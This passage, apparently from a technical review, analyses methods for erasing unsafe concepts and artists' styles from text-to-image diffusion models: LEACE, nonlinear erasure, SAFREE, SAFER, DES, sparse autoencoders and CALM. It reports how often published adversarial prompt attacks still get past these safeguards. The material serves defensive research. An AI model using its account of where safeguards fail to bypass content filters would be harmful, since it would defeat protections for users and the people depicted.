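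3. Subtract the vectors without the concept from those with it.
4. Group the differences into clusters. The average of each cluster is a "prototype", meaning one typical way in which the concept appears.

With one cluster, this amounts to averaging difference vectors, as in the steering experiments with age. With 16 clusters, a concept has 16 directions, and the safeguard steers each prompt away from the prototype that best matches it.

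Cai and colleagues used 16 prototypes for each harmful category, two for each character and one for each artist's style, based on their own judgment of how broad the concepts were. For two broad categories, sexual content and shocking content, they varied the number of prototypes from 1 to 128. In both cases, going from 1 to 16 reduced the share of images that a classifier flagged. It also lowered the CLIP score, which measures how well pictures match their prompts, although the score partly recovered with more prototypes. The drop in flagged images supports the claim that one direction is too few for a broad concept. They report no equivalent test for Van Gogh or Snoopy, so the claim that one or two directions are enough for a narrow concept has less support.

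Using the prototypes for all seven harmful categories reduced the share of images flagged as inappropriate from 35.6 to 5.2 per cent. TRCE, a competing method that retrains the model, reached 5.7 per cent, so good erasure results don't prove that a concept consists of 16 parts.

The prototypes show more clearly why broad concepts are difficult. Cai and colleagues looked up the words in CLIP's vocabulary closest to each prototype. For violence, several prototypes were close to words for riots, robbers or bloodshed, but others were close to "stadiums" and "kickoff", or to "bartender" and "waitress". Five of the 16 prototypes for illegal activity were mostly about graffiti and street art. The matches are loose, with cosine similarities mostly between 0.1 and 0.2, so the exact words matter less than the general pattern. Contact sports appeared among the prototypes for violence, and Park and colleagues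 had found combat sports close to unsafe terms in a different text encoder, using different data. Adding prototypes improves coverage of a broad concept, but the prototypes also cover some harmless content.

### Whether an artist's style is narrow

An artist's style is different from the artist's name. Style can seem like a narrow concept because people usually ask for it by name, and if "Van Gogh" always appears in the prompt, a direction for the name may be enough to block most requests. *EGLOCE* (2026) reports only limited improvement in removing styles with a method that pushes images away from a concept in CLIP's space. It attributes this to CLIP representing the general meaning of a picture well but capturing little of the local texture that defines a style. An edit can therefore lower a picture's CLIP similarity to an artist's name without visibly changing the picture.

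Cai and colleagues' experiments are consistent with this concern. When they removed Van Gogh, Monet and Picasso from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with one prototype per style, pictures without those styles changed less than under any competing method. They scored 0.18 on LPIPS, which estimates how different two pictures look to a person, compared with 0.33 to 0.74 for the others. But pictures in the erased styles also changed less than under four of the five competitors, scoring 0.44 compared with 0.47 to 0.75. This could mean the edit was precise or it left some of the style behind. LPIPS can't distinguish the two, because it measures how much a picture has changed, not whether the artist is still recognisable.

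*From Concept Erasure to Style Purification* (2026) argues against treating style as a narrow concept. It found that an artist's style depends on components spread more widely through the model than those for an ordinary object. Erasing a style also affected concepts well beyond its closest neighbours, so protecting a short list of similar artists may not be enough.

According to *SHIFT* (2026), artists and styles are also densely packed in embedding space, so steering away from Van Gogh can affect similar painters. To spare Picasso and Rembrandt, the method does nothing below a similarity threshold. The need for a threshold suggests that a Van Gogh direction overlaps with other artists even if it captures Van Gogh well.

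A whole artistic movement may be harder to capture than one painter. *Style or Signature?* (2026) found that classifiers using image encoders often identified a painting's movement by recognising the painter. When tested only on unfamiliar painters, their accuracy fell by different amounts across movements. It fell most for Surrealism, even though Surrealist painters were more individually recognisable than most. This fits the distinction between narrow and broad concepts, but text encoders may differ from image encoders.

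Styles may overlap with subjects too. Ferrara, Picascia and Rocchetti (2025), in *The Cow of Rembrandt*, combined 80 subjects with 50 artists and movements in Stable Diffusion XL, phrasing each combination four ways for 16,000 prompts. They used cross-attention to map which parts of each image the subject words and the style words influenced. They compared the overlap between the two regions with the typical overlap between other pairs of words in the prompt.

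On average, the style words mostly affected the background and texture, while the subject words affected the object itself. For Dürer, the overlap between style and subject was 0.35 lower than the baseline, on a scale from 0 to 1. For Van Gogh it was 0.12 lower, and for Rembrandt it was 0.07 higher. The model generated a cow wearing clothes when the prompt was for a cow in Rembrandt's style. A carrot in the style of Raphael Kirchner, who mostly painted women, appeared with a woman beside it.

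These maps show regions of a picture, and two words can influence the same region through perpendicular directions in the prompt embedding. Still, the clothed cow suggests that the model associates Rembrandt's name with people as well as with a way of painting. Ferrara and colleagues suspect this association comes from training data that repeatedly pairs certain artists with certain subjects. If so, deleting everything the name contributes would remove some of the model's information about portraits along with the style.

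## What deleting a linear subspace guarantees

Deleting a subspace comes with a mathematical guarantee, but only against linear probes. The theory comes from fairness research, which often aims to stop a classifier from using a person's gender or race. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved exactly when a set of vectors hides a concept from every linear probe, and derived the smallest linear edit that achieves this.

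### When no linear probe can find a concept

A linear probe can try to predict whether a prompt is about dogs from the prompt's vector x. It makes its prediction from b + Ax, where A is a matrix of weights and b is a constant. The vectors for a large set of prompts, some about dogs and some not, *linearly guard* the concept if no choice of A and b gives a lower average error than always making the same guess. The error can be any convex loss, such as the log loss that researchers usually use to train probes.

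Belrose and colleagues proved that this happens if and only if every class has the same average vector:

1. With a convex loss, replacing each prediction by the average prediction for its class never increases the average error.
2. Because the probe is linear, its average prediction for a class equals its prediction for the average vector of that class.
3. If the class averages are equal, this prediction is the same for dogs and non-dogs, so the probe can't do better than a constant guess.
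4. If the class averages differ, a probe that starts from the best constant guess and leans slightly towards the difference has a lower log loss.

Equal averages are equivalent to zero cross-covariance between the vectors and the labels. Let X_i be the i-th number in a vector, and let Z_j be 1 for members of class j and 0 for everything else. Then

Cov(X_i, Z_j) = P(Z_j = 1) × (E[X_i | Z_j = 1] − E[X_i])

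The right-hand side is zero for every i and j exactly when each class average matches the overall average. Multiplying the vectors by a matrix P turns their cross-covariance matrix Σ_XZ into PΣ_XZ, so the edit works if and only if P sends every column of Σ_XZ to zero. For dogs and non-dogs, those columns all lie along the difference between the two averages. Deleting one direction out of 768 is therefore enough, and a concept with k classes needs at most k − 1. Belrose and colleagues deleted 17 dimensions to remove 18 parts of speech from a language model's vectors. An older method, which repeatedly trains a probe and projects out its directions, deleted 360 dimensions and still left some of the information readable.

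Linear guardedness requires much less than full coverage. In the earlier example, deleting the direction that violent terms shared removed only 9 per cent of their squared length, but it would defeat every linear probe if the average embeddings of violent and harmless terms differed only along that direction.

### The smallest edit that works

An orthogonal projection, the kind described so far, can achieve linear guardedness, but it usually changes the vectors more than necessary. The LEACE formula is

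r(x) = x − W⁺QW(x − μ)

Here μ is the average vector. W is a whitening matrix, which transforms the data so that it varies equally in every direction, and W⁺ reverses this. Q is the orthogonal projection onto the columns of WΣ_XZ. For a concept with two classes, let δ be the difference between their averages and Σ the covariance matrix of the vectors. If Σ is invertible, the formula becomes

r(x) = x − δ · δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ)

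Without the two Σ⁻¹ terms, this would be an orthogonal projection around the mean. Both edits move x along δ, but by different amounts.

Suppose the first coordinate of a vector is a dog score plus a brightness score, each either 1 or −1, and the second coordinate is the brightness score alone. Dog prompts then have the vectors (2, 1) and (0, −1), and other prompts have (0, 1) and (−2, −1). If all four are equally common, the class averages are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so δ points along the first coordinate. An orthogonal projection sets that coordinate to zero, which deletes the brightness score in it along with the dog score. LEACE uses the second coordinate to separate the two scores and subtracts only the dog score, leaving (1, 1) for bright prompts and (−1, −1) for dark ones. The average squared change is 1 for LEACE and 2 for the orthogonal projection.

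LEACE is an oblique projection because it moves the vectors along δ onto a line that need not be perpendicular to δ. The condition PΣ_XZ = 0 determines which directions P must remove, but not where the projected vectors must lie. The best choice depends on the correlations in the data. An orthogonal projection is optimal only in special cases, such as when the data varies equally in every direction.

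If a prompt embedding linearly guards a concept, so do the keys and values in every cross-attention layer, because they are linear functions of it. However, the guarantee is exact only for the data used to fit the eraser. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied LEACE to photographs of faces encoded by CLIP's image encoder and three others. It measured leakage as the probability that a classifier ranks a random face with the attribute above a random face without it, so 0.5 means guessing. On the fitting data, linear probes scored exactly 0.5, but the theorem requires that score, so it is no evidence that the concept has gone. On new faces, linear probes scored 0.54 to 0.55, while small neural networks scored 0.86 to 0.90.

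### When the concept depends on two numbers together

Suppose dog prompts have the vectors (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and other prompts have (1, −1) and (−1, 1), all equally often. Both class averages are (0, 0), so the vectors already linearly guard the concept and LEACE leaves them unchanged. But the product of the two numbers is 1 for every dog prompt and −1 for every other prompt, so a nonlinear classifier can separate them perfectly. Even a linear rule that labels a prompt "dog" only if its two numbers add up to more than 1 is right for three of the four vectors. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns convex losses, not accuracy at a hand-picked threshold.

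An image generator processes prompt embeddings nonlinearly, and its cross-attention can combine two numbers in much this way because it multiplies each value by a weight that depends on the keys. Suppose one prompt position has the first number as its scaled attention score and the second as its value, and the only other position has a score and a value of zero. The attention output is then 0.73 or −0.27 for the dog prompts and −0.73 or 0.27 for the others. The class averages are now 0.23 and −0.23, so a linear probe of the output can do better than guessing. A single attention layer can therefore undo linear guardedness, although the example doesn't show that Stable Diffusion 1.4 stores any concept like this.

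In *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022) found a related problem. A softmax classifier with more than two classes can make predictions from guarded vectors that completely reveal the erased concept.

### The cost of nonlinear erasure

In the four-point example, deleting the first coordinate would prevent any reader from telling which points are dogs, because the remaining coordinate is 1 and −1 equally often in both groups. The deletion would also remove any other information in the first coordinate.

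*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) introduces LEOPARD, a method that searches for projections of this kind. It learns an orthogonal projection that gives each class the same distribution of vectors, not only the same average. It measures the remaining difference by comparing the averages of infinitely many nonlinear features, which all match only if the distributions are identical. The strongest version applies an orthogonal form of LEACE first. The method assumes that the concept lies within a subspace and has discrete classes.

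*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) instead transforms the vectors with a series of neural networks, reducing their statistical dependence on the concept at each stage. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) trains an encoder and a decoder. The encoder produces a new vector that should be independent of the concept. The decoder must rebuild the original from that vector plus the concept's label, so the encoder has to keep everything except the concept.

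All three teams tried to remove gender from a language model's vectors for short biographies while preserving the person's profession. The table shows how accurately nonlinear probes could predict gender and profession afterwards. The first three rows come from Saillenfest and Lemberger, and the others from Simai and colleagues, so small differences between the two sets of rows mean little.

| Method | Gender (%) | Profession (%) |
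|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 99.4 | 80.0 |
| LEOPARD, keeping 150 of 768 dimensions | 55.9 | 65.5 |
| LEOPARD, keeping 50 dimensions | 54.1 | 54.1 |
| Obliviator, without profession labels | about 56 | about 56 |
| Obliviator, with profession labels | about 56 | about 61 |
| Encoder and decoder | about 56 | about 74 |

Always guessing the more common gender would be right about 54 per cent of the time. LEOPARD got close to that rate only by deleting most of the space. The encoder and decoder kept much more information about professions, which suggests that much of the earlier loss came from the methods. The loss also depends on the choice of model. Akbari and colleagues lost only a little accuracy on professions when they used vectors from the newer language model DeepSeek and gave their method the profession labels.

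Nonlinear erasure is also harder to verify. Saillenfest and Lemberger found that an older method, KRaM, reduced the accuracy of predicting gender to within 3 points of chance. Akbari and colleagues tried several nonlinear probes and reported the most accurate. They found that every older method they compared, including KRaM, left accuracy at least 8 points above chance. The teams trained the erasers separately, which may explain part of the gap, but a low score from one probe doesn't rule out that another would do better.

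Prompt embeddings pose a further difficulty because the generator uses 77 vectors together. If the two numbers in the four-point example were at different positions, the dog could be identified from both positions together, even though neither alone would contain any information about it. A nonlinear eraser would therefore have to process the whole sequence at once.

### Concepts that leak within a group

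A concept can also remain linearly readable within a group of prompts that share another feature. Suppose half of all prompts are set outdoors, and dogs appear in 80 per cent of the outdoor prompts and 20 per cent of the indoor ones. An engineer uses LEACE to remove the dogs but wants to keep the setting. LEACE makes the average vector for prompts with dogs equal to the average for prompts without them. If dogs then made no difference to the average within either setting, the average for dog prompts would be 80 per cent of the outdoor average plus 20 per cent of the indoor average, and the proportions would be reversed for prompts without dogs. These two mixtures can be equal only if the outdoor and indoor averages are equal, in which case no linear probe could tell the settings apart. So if the setting is still linearly readable, dogs must be too, within at least one of the settings.

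He and colleagues proved this for any two-valued task and attribute that are statistically associated. They tested it on chest X-rays, where the task was to detect a collapsed lung and the attribute to hide was whether the patient had a chest tube, a common treatment for one. After LEACE, an attacker who knew the diagnosis still scored 0.771 for detecting the tube, down from 0.870. A linear probe's score for the diagnosis fell from 0.907 to 0.731. When they instead equalised the averages within each diagnosis group, the diagnosis score was higher, at 0.865, and the tube score was almost the same, at 0.767.

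Most of this leakage was nonlinear. A linear attacker scored 0.606, partly because the eraser was applied to new patients. When LEACE was fitted to the released vectors themselves, linear attackers scored only 0.564 and 0.530 in the two diagnosis groups. The linear leakage that the proof shows is unavoidable can therefore be small, even when the association is strong.

The result still matters for image models because the generator also receives the rest of the prompt, which gives it the same context the attacker had. If an edit equalises the average embeddings of violent and harmless prompts overall, the generator could still distinguish violent from harmless prompts about boxing.

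### Whether complete removal is possible

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Representation Intervention Really Identify Desired Concepts and Elicit Alignment?*, claimed to prove that perfectly removing a concept is infeasible in general nonlinear settings. According to their theorem, if vectors contain information about a concept, any edit that makes them independent of it without making them all identical must change them more than replacing them all with their average would.

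The theorem is false as stated. In the example with dogs and brightness, LEACE's output depends only on brightness, so it is fully independent of the dog, and the average squared change is 1. Replacing every vector with the overall average, (0, 0), would raise that change to 3. Yang and colleagues mistakenly treat an output that is independent of the concept as if it were constant once the concept is known, but independence requires only that the output have the same distribution for every class. They also equate linear guardedness with independence, and the four-point example shows that the two differ.

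Simai and colleagues give a more defensible condition. They assume that a concept and some remaining content together determine each vector, that no two combinations produce the same vector, and that the concept and the content are statistically independent. Under these assumptions, if their encoder's output is independent of the concept and their decoder rebuilds every vector perfectly, the output keeps all of the remaining content. If the concept and the content are dependent, the content carries some information about the concept, so no method can remove all of that information and still keep all of the content. In their simulations, small departures from independence caused only small losses.

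Even when perfect removal is possible in principle, a way to achieve it may be impractical to find. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) presents an eraser that guarantees perfect removal, but only if the vectors have finitely many possible values and their distribution is known. That distribution is hard to estimate from limited data, and people can write prompts in endless ways. Belrose and colleagues suspect that blocking every nonlinear reader without damaging the vectors is computationally intractable unless the process that generated the data is known in detail, because in the worst case a network could encode a concept like a cipher.

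Independence is also least plausible for broad concepts such as violence, which share so much of their content with harmless neighbours.

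## Removing a concept from the prompt embedding

An engineer can remove a concept without changing the image generator by editing the prompt embedding before the generator receives it. The edit takes little compute and can differ from one prompt to the next. This matters because applying a projection to every vector of every prompt also damages harmless prompts.

### SAFREE's selective projection

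Yoon, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *SAFREE*, designed a safeguard that many later methods extend or compete with. The user lists terms for the unwanted concept, and their embeddings form the columns of a matrix C. The matrix P_C = C(CᵀC)⁻¹Cᵀ then projects onto the subspace that these terms span. SAFREE edits a prompt with vectors p₁ to p_N as follows:

1. Leave out one vector, p_i, and average the others. Call this average a_i.
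2. Measure how much of the average lies outside the unwanted subspace: d_i = ‖(I − P_C)a_i‖.
3. Flag the token if d_i is more than 1 per cent above the mean of the other distances. If the rest of the prompt lies further from the subspace without this token, the token was probably pulling the prompt towards it.
4. Replace each flagged vector with P_I(I − P_C)p_i, where P_I projects onto the span of the averages a₁ to a_N. Leave the other vectors alone.
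5. Use the edited embedding up to denoising step t′ and the original one afterwards, where t′ = 10 × sigmoid(1 − cos(p, p_proj)), rounded. Here p_proj is the prompt embedding with every vector projected, and the sigmoid function squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.

Suppose the unwanted subspace is the first coordinate axis, and a prompt has the vectors (0, 1) for "photo", (2, 0) for "dog" and (0, 1) for "beach". The average without "dog" is (0, 1), at a distance of 1 from the subspace. The average without "photo" or without "beach" is (1, 0.5), at a distance of 0.5. SAFREE therefore flags only "dog".

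However, the distance doesn't depend on the part of a vector that lies inside the subspace, so the result would be the same if the vector for "dog" were (0, 0). The test finds tokens that contribute little outside the subspace, and these match the tokens tied to the concept only if all the vectors have similar lengths. The threshold also depends on the other tokens in the prompt, so SAFREE can flag a word even when the prompt has nothing to do with the concept.

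The projection P_I in step 4 keeps the edited vector within the span of the prompt's own vectors, so that the generator receives something close to its usual input. But this second projection can restore part of what the first one removed. Suppose the whole prompt lies along the line through the origin and (1, 1), and the first coordinate represents the unwanted concept. Setting the first coordinate of (1, 1) to zero gives (0, 1), and projecting back onto the line gives (0.5, 0.5), which restores half of the unwanted component. Longer prompts span more dimensions, so the effect should be weaker for them.

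In step 5, t′ can only range from 5 to 8.8 because a cosine lies between −1 and 1, so SAFREE edits between five and nine denoising steps whatever the prompt. SAFREE also weakens some low-frequency features inside the generator during those steps.

### How well SAFREE works

SAFREE cut the attack success rate for nudity in Stable Diffusion 1.4 from 17.8 to 3.4 per cent on I2P, a benchmark of real users' prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images. The CLIP score for ordinary captions fell only from 31.3 to 31.1.

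Adversarial prompts were harder to stop. The table shows attack success rates for nudity, before and after adding SAFREE, on prompts from four published attack methods. The 2024 figures come from Yoon and colleagues' own tests. Ahn and Jung ran the 2025 tests in *Mitigating Sexual Content Generation via Embedding Distortion in Text-conditioned Diffusion Models*, and Park and colleagues ran the 2026 tests. Both later teams were also testing their own rival methods.

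| Test | Ring-A-Bell | MMA-Diffusion | P4D | UnlearnDiff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 83.1 → 11.4 | 95.7 → 58.5 | 98.7 → 38.4 | 69.7 → 28.2 |
| 2025, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 98.1 → 76.6 | 73.9 → 41.2 | 94.9 → 48.9 | – |
| 2026, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 79.7 → 27.8 | 96.2 → 60.3 | – | 80.2 → 28.4 |

The teams' results broadly agree except on Ring-A-Bell, where the different starting rates suggest that they used different prompts. SAFREE clearly helps, but more than a quarter of the attempts still succeeded in most of these tests. In the 2026 comparison, adding a second safeguard that guides the denoising lowered the success rate to 7.6 per cent on Ring-A-Bell, but only to 58.1 per cent on MMA-Diffusion.

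Park and colleagues also tried SAFREE on newer models with the Ring-A-Bell prompts. It lowered the rate from 69.6 to 30.4 per cent in Stable Diffusion XL, but only from 73.4 to 72.2 in FLUX.1. In OmniGen2 it lowered the rate from 62.0 to 32.9 per cent, but also lowered the CLIP score from 0.268 to 0.194.

An experiment by Yoon and colleagues suggests that most of the protection comes from finding the right tokens and that the projection itself adds little. When they replaced the flagged vectors with an empty token's vector instead of projecting them, the P4D rate was 43.0 per cent, compared with 41.7 per cent for projection. On MMA-Diffusion, replacement worked better than projection, with a rate of 51.2 per cent compared with 59.7 per cent. Projection preserved ordinary pictures slightly better, with an FID of 36.5 compared with 37.6.

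The damage is clearer with artistic styles. After SAFREE removed Van Gogh, the language model GPT-4o recognised the artist in 35 per cent of pictures prompted in his style, down from 95 per cent. Its accuracy for other artists fell from 95 to 85 per cent. When SAFREE removed the contemporary illustrator Kelly McKernan, recognition of the style fell from 80 to 40 per cent. But pictures in other artists' styles changed almost as much as those in McKernan's, with LPIPS scores of 0.39 and 0.40 respectively. GPT-4o still recognised most of the other artists, so SAFREE altered the pictures but largely kept their styles.

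### Finding a better direction

A list of words can miss requests that don't name the concept. For example, the title "Starry Night" evokes Van Gogh's style without his name. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Reliable Diffusion Models via Subspace Projection*, therefore start from a painting. Their method, SAFER, uses textual inversion to learn a new word for what the painting shows. It puts this word into prompts about many different objects and encodes them. Chen and colleagues model each resulting vector as

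e_i = α_i v_c + o_i + κ_i

where v_c is the concept's direction, α_i its strength in that prompt, o_i the contribution of the object, and κ_i everything else. The objects vary and the concept doesn't, so they expect the main direction among the vectors to be v_c. They call this direction u₁ and delete it with the projection I − u₁u₁ᵀ.

Chen and colleagues' derivation has a gap. They argue that the objects contribute nothing to the vectors' covariance because they vary independently, but independence removes only the cross terms, and the objects' own variation remains. If the vectors aren't centred, the first direction will mostly follow their average, which includes anything else the prompts share, such as being descriptions of paintings. In the paper's example pictures, deleting the first direction removed Van Gogh's style and kept the subject, whereas deleting the second left the style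 visible. So the first direction contains the style, though it may contain other things too.

One painting can't represent all of an artist's work, so SAFER computes a direction for each of several paintings and applies the projections one after another. These directions probably overlap, since the paintings share an artist. Removing one direction can then bring back a little of another that was removed earlier. The formula with (UᵀU)⁻¹ avoids this by removing all the directions at once.

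Chen and colleagues compared three ways to erase Monet's style. A direction built from his name worked when the prompt contained only the name, but failed when the prompt referred to his paintings. A direction learned from *Water Lilies* removed the style for prompts that mentioned water lilies, but left traces of it for prompts that mentioned *Impression, Sunrise*. Learning the direction from more paintings removed those traces. The evidence is a selection of pictures without success rates, but it supports the idea that better examples help a direction work on more prompts.

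Across ten kinds of object in Stable Diffusion 1.4, SAFER reduced the share of images in which CLIP recognised the erased object from 98.6 to 8.2 per cent. With synonyms in the prompt, the share fell from 83.6 to 8.0 per cent. Both results are close to the 10 per cent expected from guessing among ten classes, so little of the objects remained for CLIP to recognise. In images generated from I2P prompts, a nudity detector found 22 exposed body parts, down from 376 without SAFER.

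The wider subspace also did more damage, and recognition of the nine objects that should have been unaffected fell from 98.6 to 91.1 per cent. MACE, which edits the generator, kept it at 97.4 per cent and erased the target almost as well. Removing Van Gogh lowered the similarity between generated pictures and real paintings from 0.89 to 0.30 for his style, and from 0.68 to 0.48 for other styles. Chen and colleagues tested synonyms and painting titles but no optimised adversarial prompts, so their claim that even users with full access to the model would struggle to bypass SAFER is untested.

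A direction can also come from the generator's behaviour instead of from examples of the concept. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Responsible Diffusion Models via Constraining Text Embeddings within Safe Regions*, first subtracted one prompt's embedding from another's, but the resulting direction changed unrelated parts of the picture too. They then trained a correction d to minimise

‖ε(z, c + d) − [ε(z) − w(ε(z, c₀) − ε(z))]‖²

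Here z is the noisy image, c an unsafe prompt and c₀ the concept to avoid. The term in square brackets is the noise prediction that guidance would give if it pushed away from c₀ with strength w. The correction to the prompt embedding is therefore trained to have the same effect as this guidance. It has a row for each of the 77 positions, but every row is a multiple of the same direction. The safeguard adds this correction to every prompt, including harmless ones.

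Adding a fixed correction to every prompt embedding assumes that moving in the same direction makes any prompt safer. Unlike projection, this removes no information. The difference between any two embeddings stays the same, so a linear probe could separate unsafe from harmless prompts as well as before. The method works only to the extent that the generator responds differently to the shifted embeddings.

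In Stable Diffusion 1.4, this method cut the share of I2P images that at least one of two classifiers flagged from 40 to 12 per cent. On Ring-A-Bell prompts, the rate for violence fell from 97.6 to 11.6 per cent. The rate for nudity was 31.6 per cent, compared with 94.7 per cent for an ordinary negative prompt, which steers image generation away from a list of words. On everyday captions from the COCO dataset, the FID rose from 14.3 to 15.1 and the CLIP score fell from 0.263 to 0.259, both small changes. These captions rarely describe anything close to violence or nudity, so they are a weak test of whether shifting every prompt embedding harms images of medical or sporting scenes.

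### Replacing the direction with a learned transformation

Ahn and Jung gave up on a fixed direction and retrained the text encoder. Their method, DES, uses 6,911 pairs of unsafe and safe prompts. For each unsafe prompt, it finds the safe prompt whose vector s is least similar, and sets the target

t = s − λn/‖n‖

where n is the original vector for "nudity" and λ controls how far the target moves away from it. Training turns the unsafe vectors towards their targets and holds the safe vectors close to their original directions. It also makes the word "nudity" encode like an empty prompt. The retraining takes about 90 seconds and doesn't slow down image generation.

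DES assumes that adversarial prompts lie in the same region as ordinary unsafe ones, so that training on readable sentences will move both. It doesn't require unsafe prompts to share a line or a small subspace. Ahn and Jung checked the assumption by measuring the cosine similarity between adversarial prompts and the original "nudity" vector. The similarity was positive before retraining and negative afterwards, even though the training data contained no adversarial prompts.

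In Stable Diffusion 1.5, DES reduced the average success rate of four sets of adversarial prompts from 78.0 to 0.5 per cent, compared with 44.3 per cent for SAFREE. When attackers had full access to the retrained model, the attacks' average success rate against DES rose to 6.5 per cent, and the most successful attack reached 18.3 per cent. On I2P, DES reduced the number of exposed body parts detected from 851 to 16. It did little harm to ordinary pictures. The CLIP score fell from 26.5 to 25.5, and the FID improved slightly.

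DES also worked on a narrow concept. For Van Gogh in Stable Diffusion 1.4, it reduced the success rate of an adversarial attack from 100 to 2 per cent and left the FID almost unchanged. Extending it to violence, hate and other categories in version 1.5 lowered the average rate of harmful images from 30.1 to 1.9 per cent. But the FID rose from 16.6 to 19.1 and the CLIP score fell to 24.9, so removing more kinds of content still degraded the images more.

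Sparse autoencoders offer a middle way between one direction and a retrained encoder. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites each vector as a sum of a few features chosen from a large learned dictionary:

e ≈ b + z₁f₁ + z₂f₂ + … , with at most k of the z's different from zero

Each feature f is a direction, and its activation z determines how much of it the vector contains. The dictionary has more features than the vector has dimensions, so the features can't all be perpendicular. But only a few are active at once, and the active set changes from word to word.

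Tian, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing*, insert a sparse autoencoder partway through Stable Diffusion 1.4's text encoder. To erase a concept, they list its most active features and remove any that are also active for a set of concepts to keep. They then scale down the activations of the remaining features and rebuild the vector. Later layers of the encoder process the edited vectors, so the change can also reach the end marker and padding. Rebuilding introduces its own errors, so the method edits a vector only when the size of the error indicates that the concept is present, and otherwise passes on the original.

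This method assumes that every unwanted concept has some features that no harmless concept needs, which is plausible for names. After Tian and colleagues erased 50 celebrities, a face classifier recognised none of them, but it still recognised 100 other celebrities in 89 per cent of images. On 10,000 prompts written by real users and not included in the autoencoder's training data, the pictures had an FID of 0.9 relative to the original model's, compared with 4.2 for the next-best method.

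Removing nudity reduced the number of exposed body parts detected on I2P from 743 to 18 and lowered the CLIP score on COCO from 31.0 to 30.4. The UnlearnDiff attack succeeded 12.6 per cent of the time, compared with 21.1 per cent against AdvUnlearn, which retrains the text encoder on adversarial prompts. For a broad concept such as violence, excluding features shared with harmless prompts could eliminate much of the list of features to remove, but including them would damage those prompts. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) make the more basic objection in *PEAK* that editing the text side breaks the link between words and a concept but leaves the generator able to draw it.

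### Moving only the offending tokens

Park and colleagues' own safeguard, CALM, keeps linear directions but changes when and how it uses them. A language model wrote 30 pairs of terms for each of seven harmful categories. Each pair matches an unsafe term with a harmless one that is close to it in some way, such as "riot" with "protest" or "shooting" with "photography". For a prompt with pooled vector x, CALM scores each pair by

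cos(x, unsafe term) − cos(x, harmless term)

and combines the scores within each category. It selects up to three categories with positive scores, and if there are none, it leaves the prompt alone.

For each selected category, a direction q of length one points from the harmless terms towards the unsafe ones. CALM obtains it by averaging the differences between the paired vectors. It then checks each token's vector h and edits it only if q·h + 0.05‖h‖ is positive. If only one category applies, the edit is

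h − (q·h + 0.05‖h‖)q

Let q be (1, 0) and h be (3, 4), which has length 5. Then q·h is 3 and the margin is 0.25, so CALM moves h to (−0.25, 4), just past the boundary on the harmless side. A plain projection would move it to (0, 4). The vector (−3, 4) is already on the harmless side, so CALM leaves it unchanged, while a projection would move it to (0, 4) too. CALM thus assumes that each category has a boundary between unsafe and harmless meanings, not that everything along q is bad.

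CALM makes a similar correction to the guidance during the first 30 per cent of denoising steps. It subtracts the part of the guidance that points from the noise prediction for the harmless terms towards the prediction for the unsafe terms.

In Stable Diffusion 1.4, CALM lowered the attack success rate to 7.6 per cent on Ring-A-Bell, 17.6 on UnlearnDiff and 18.2 on MMA-Diffusion. SAFREE's rates in the same 2026 tests were 27.8, 28.4 and 60.3. On ordinary captions, CALM's CLIP score was 0.309, compared with 0.312 for the unprotected model, and its FID was almost unchanged. CALM also did better outside nudity. Across 20 kinds of harm, a vision-language model judged 11.5 per cent of its images unsafe, compared with 20.5 for SAFREE and 32.0 without a safeguard. These tests used existing prompts, and Park and colleagues acknowledge that attacks designed against CALM by someone who knows its word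 pairs and thresholds would be harder to stop.

### Whether the gains come from better directions

Better directions help, but the larger gains against adversarial prompts seem to come from not applying the same projection to everything. CALM is a useful test of this because its directions are as fixed as SAFREE's. It computes one direction per category in advance and uses the prompt only to choose which directions to apply and to which tokens.

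Park and colleagues removed parts of CALM in turn, using the same small samples of prompts on which deleting a pooled unsafe subspace had left an attack success rate of 46 per cent. CALM's edit to the prompt embedding, without the correction to the guidance, lowered the rate to 10.0 per cent, and the full method lowered it to 6.7. Allowing all seven categories, rather than only the three most relevant, also gave 6.7 per cent, so that selection doesn't explain the improvement. The paired directions, the one-sided move across a boundary, or both might explain it, but the experiment doesn't separate them. The results varied between samples, with standard deviations of about seven percentage points for the pooled deletion and six for the full method.

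The exact words matter less than for a pooled subspace. On the same prompts, CALM's success rate was 8.9 per cent with a quarter of the pairs and 10.0 per cent with the full list. When two other language models wrote new lists, the rates on the three attack benchmarks stayed between 1 and 21 per cent.

Park and colleagues compared three edits that each used 16 directions. Directions built from unsafe–harmless pairs preserved harmless embeddings better than directions built from unsafe terms alone. Applying the pair-based directions only to prompts in the matching category preserved harmless embeddings better still.

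Using the prompt to choose which directions to remove can also make a safeguard less effective. Xiang and colleagues proposed choosing the single most relevant category of harm at each step, but in Park and colleagues' tests, adding this to SAFREE raised its Ring-A-Bell rate from 27.8 to 72.2 per cent. This may be because an adversarial prompt can appear closest to the wrong category, so the safeguard removes the wrong directions.

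The even lower rates for DES are harder to attribute to geometry. DES learns from thousands of prompt pairs, while SAFREE needs only a short list of words. In Ahn and Jung's tests, the average attack success rate was also low, at 3.0 per cent, for SalUn, which retrains the image generator instead of the text encoder. SalUn's pictures matched ordinary captions less well than those from DES, with a CLIP score of 24.8 compared with 25.5.

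## Removing a concept inside cross-attention

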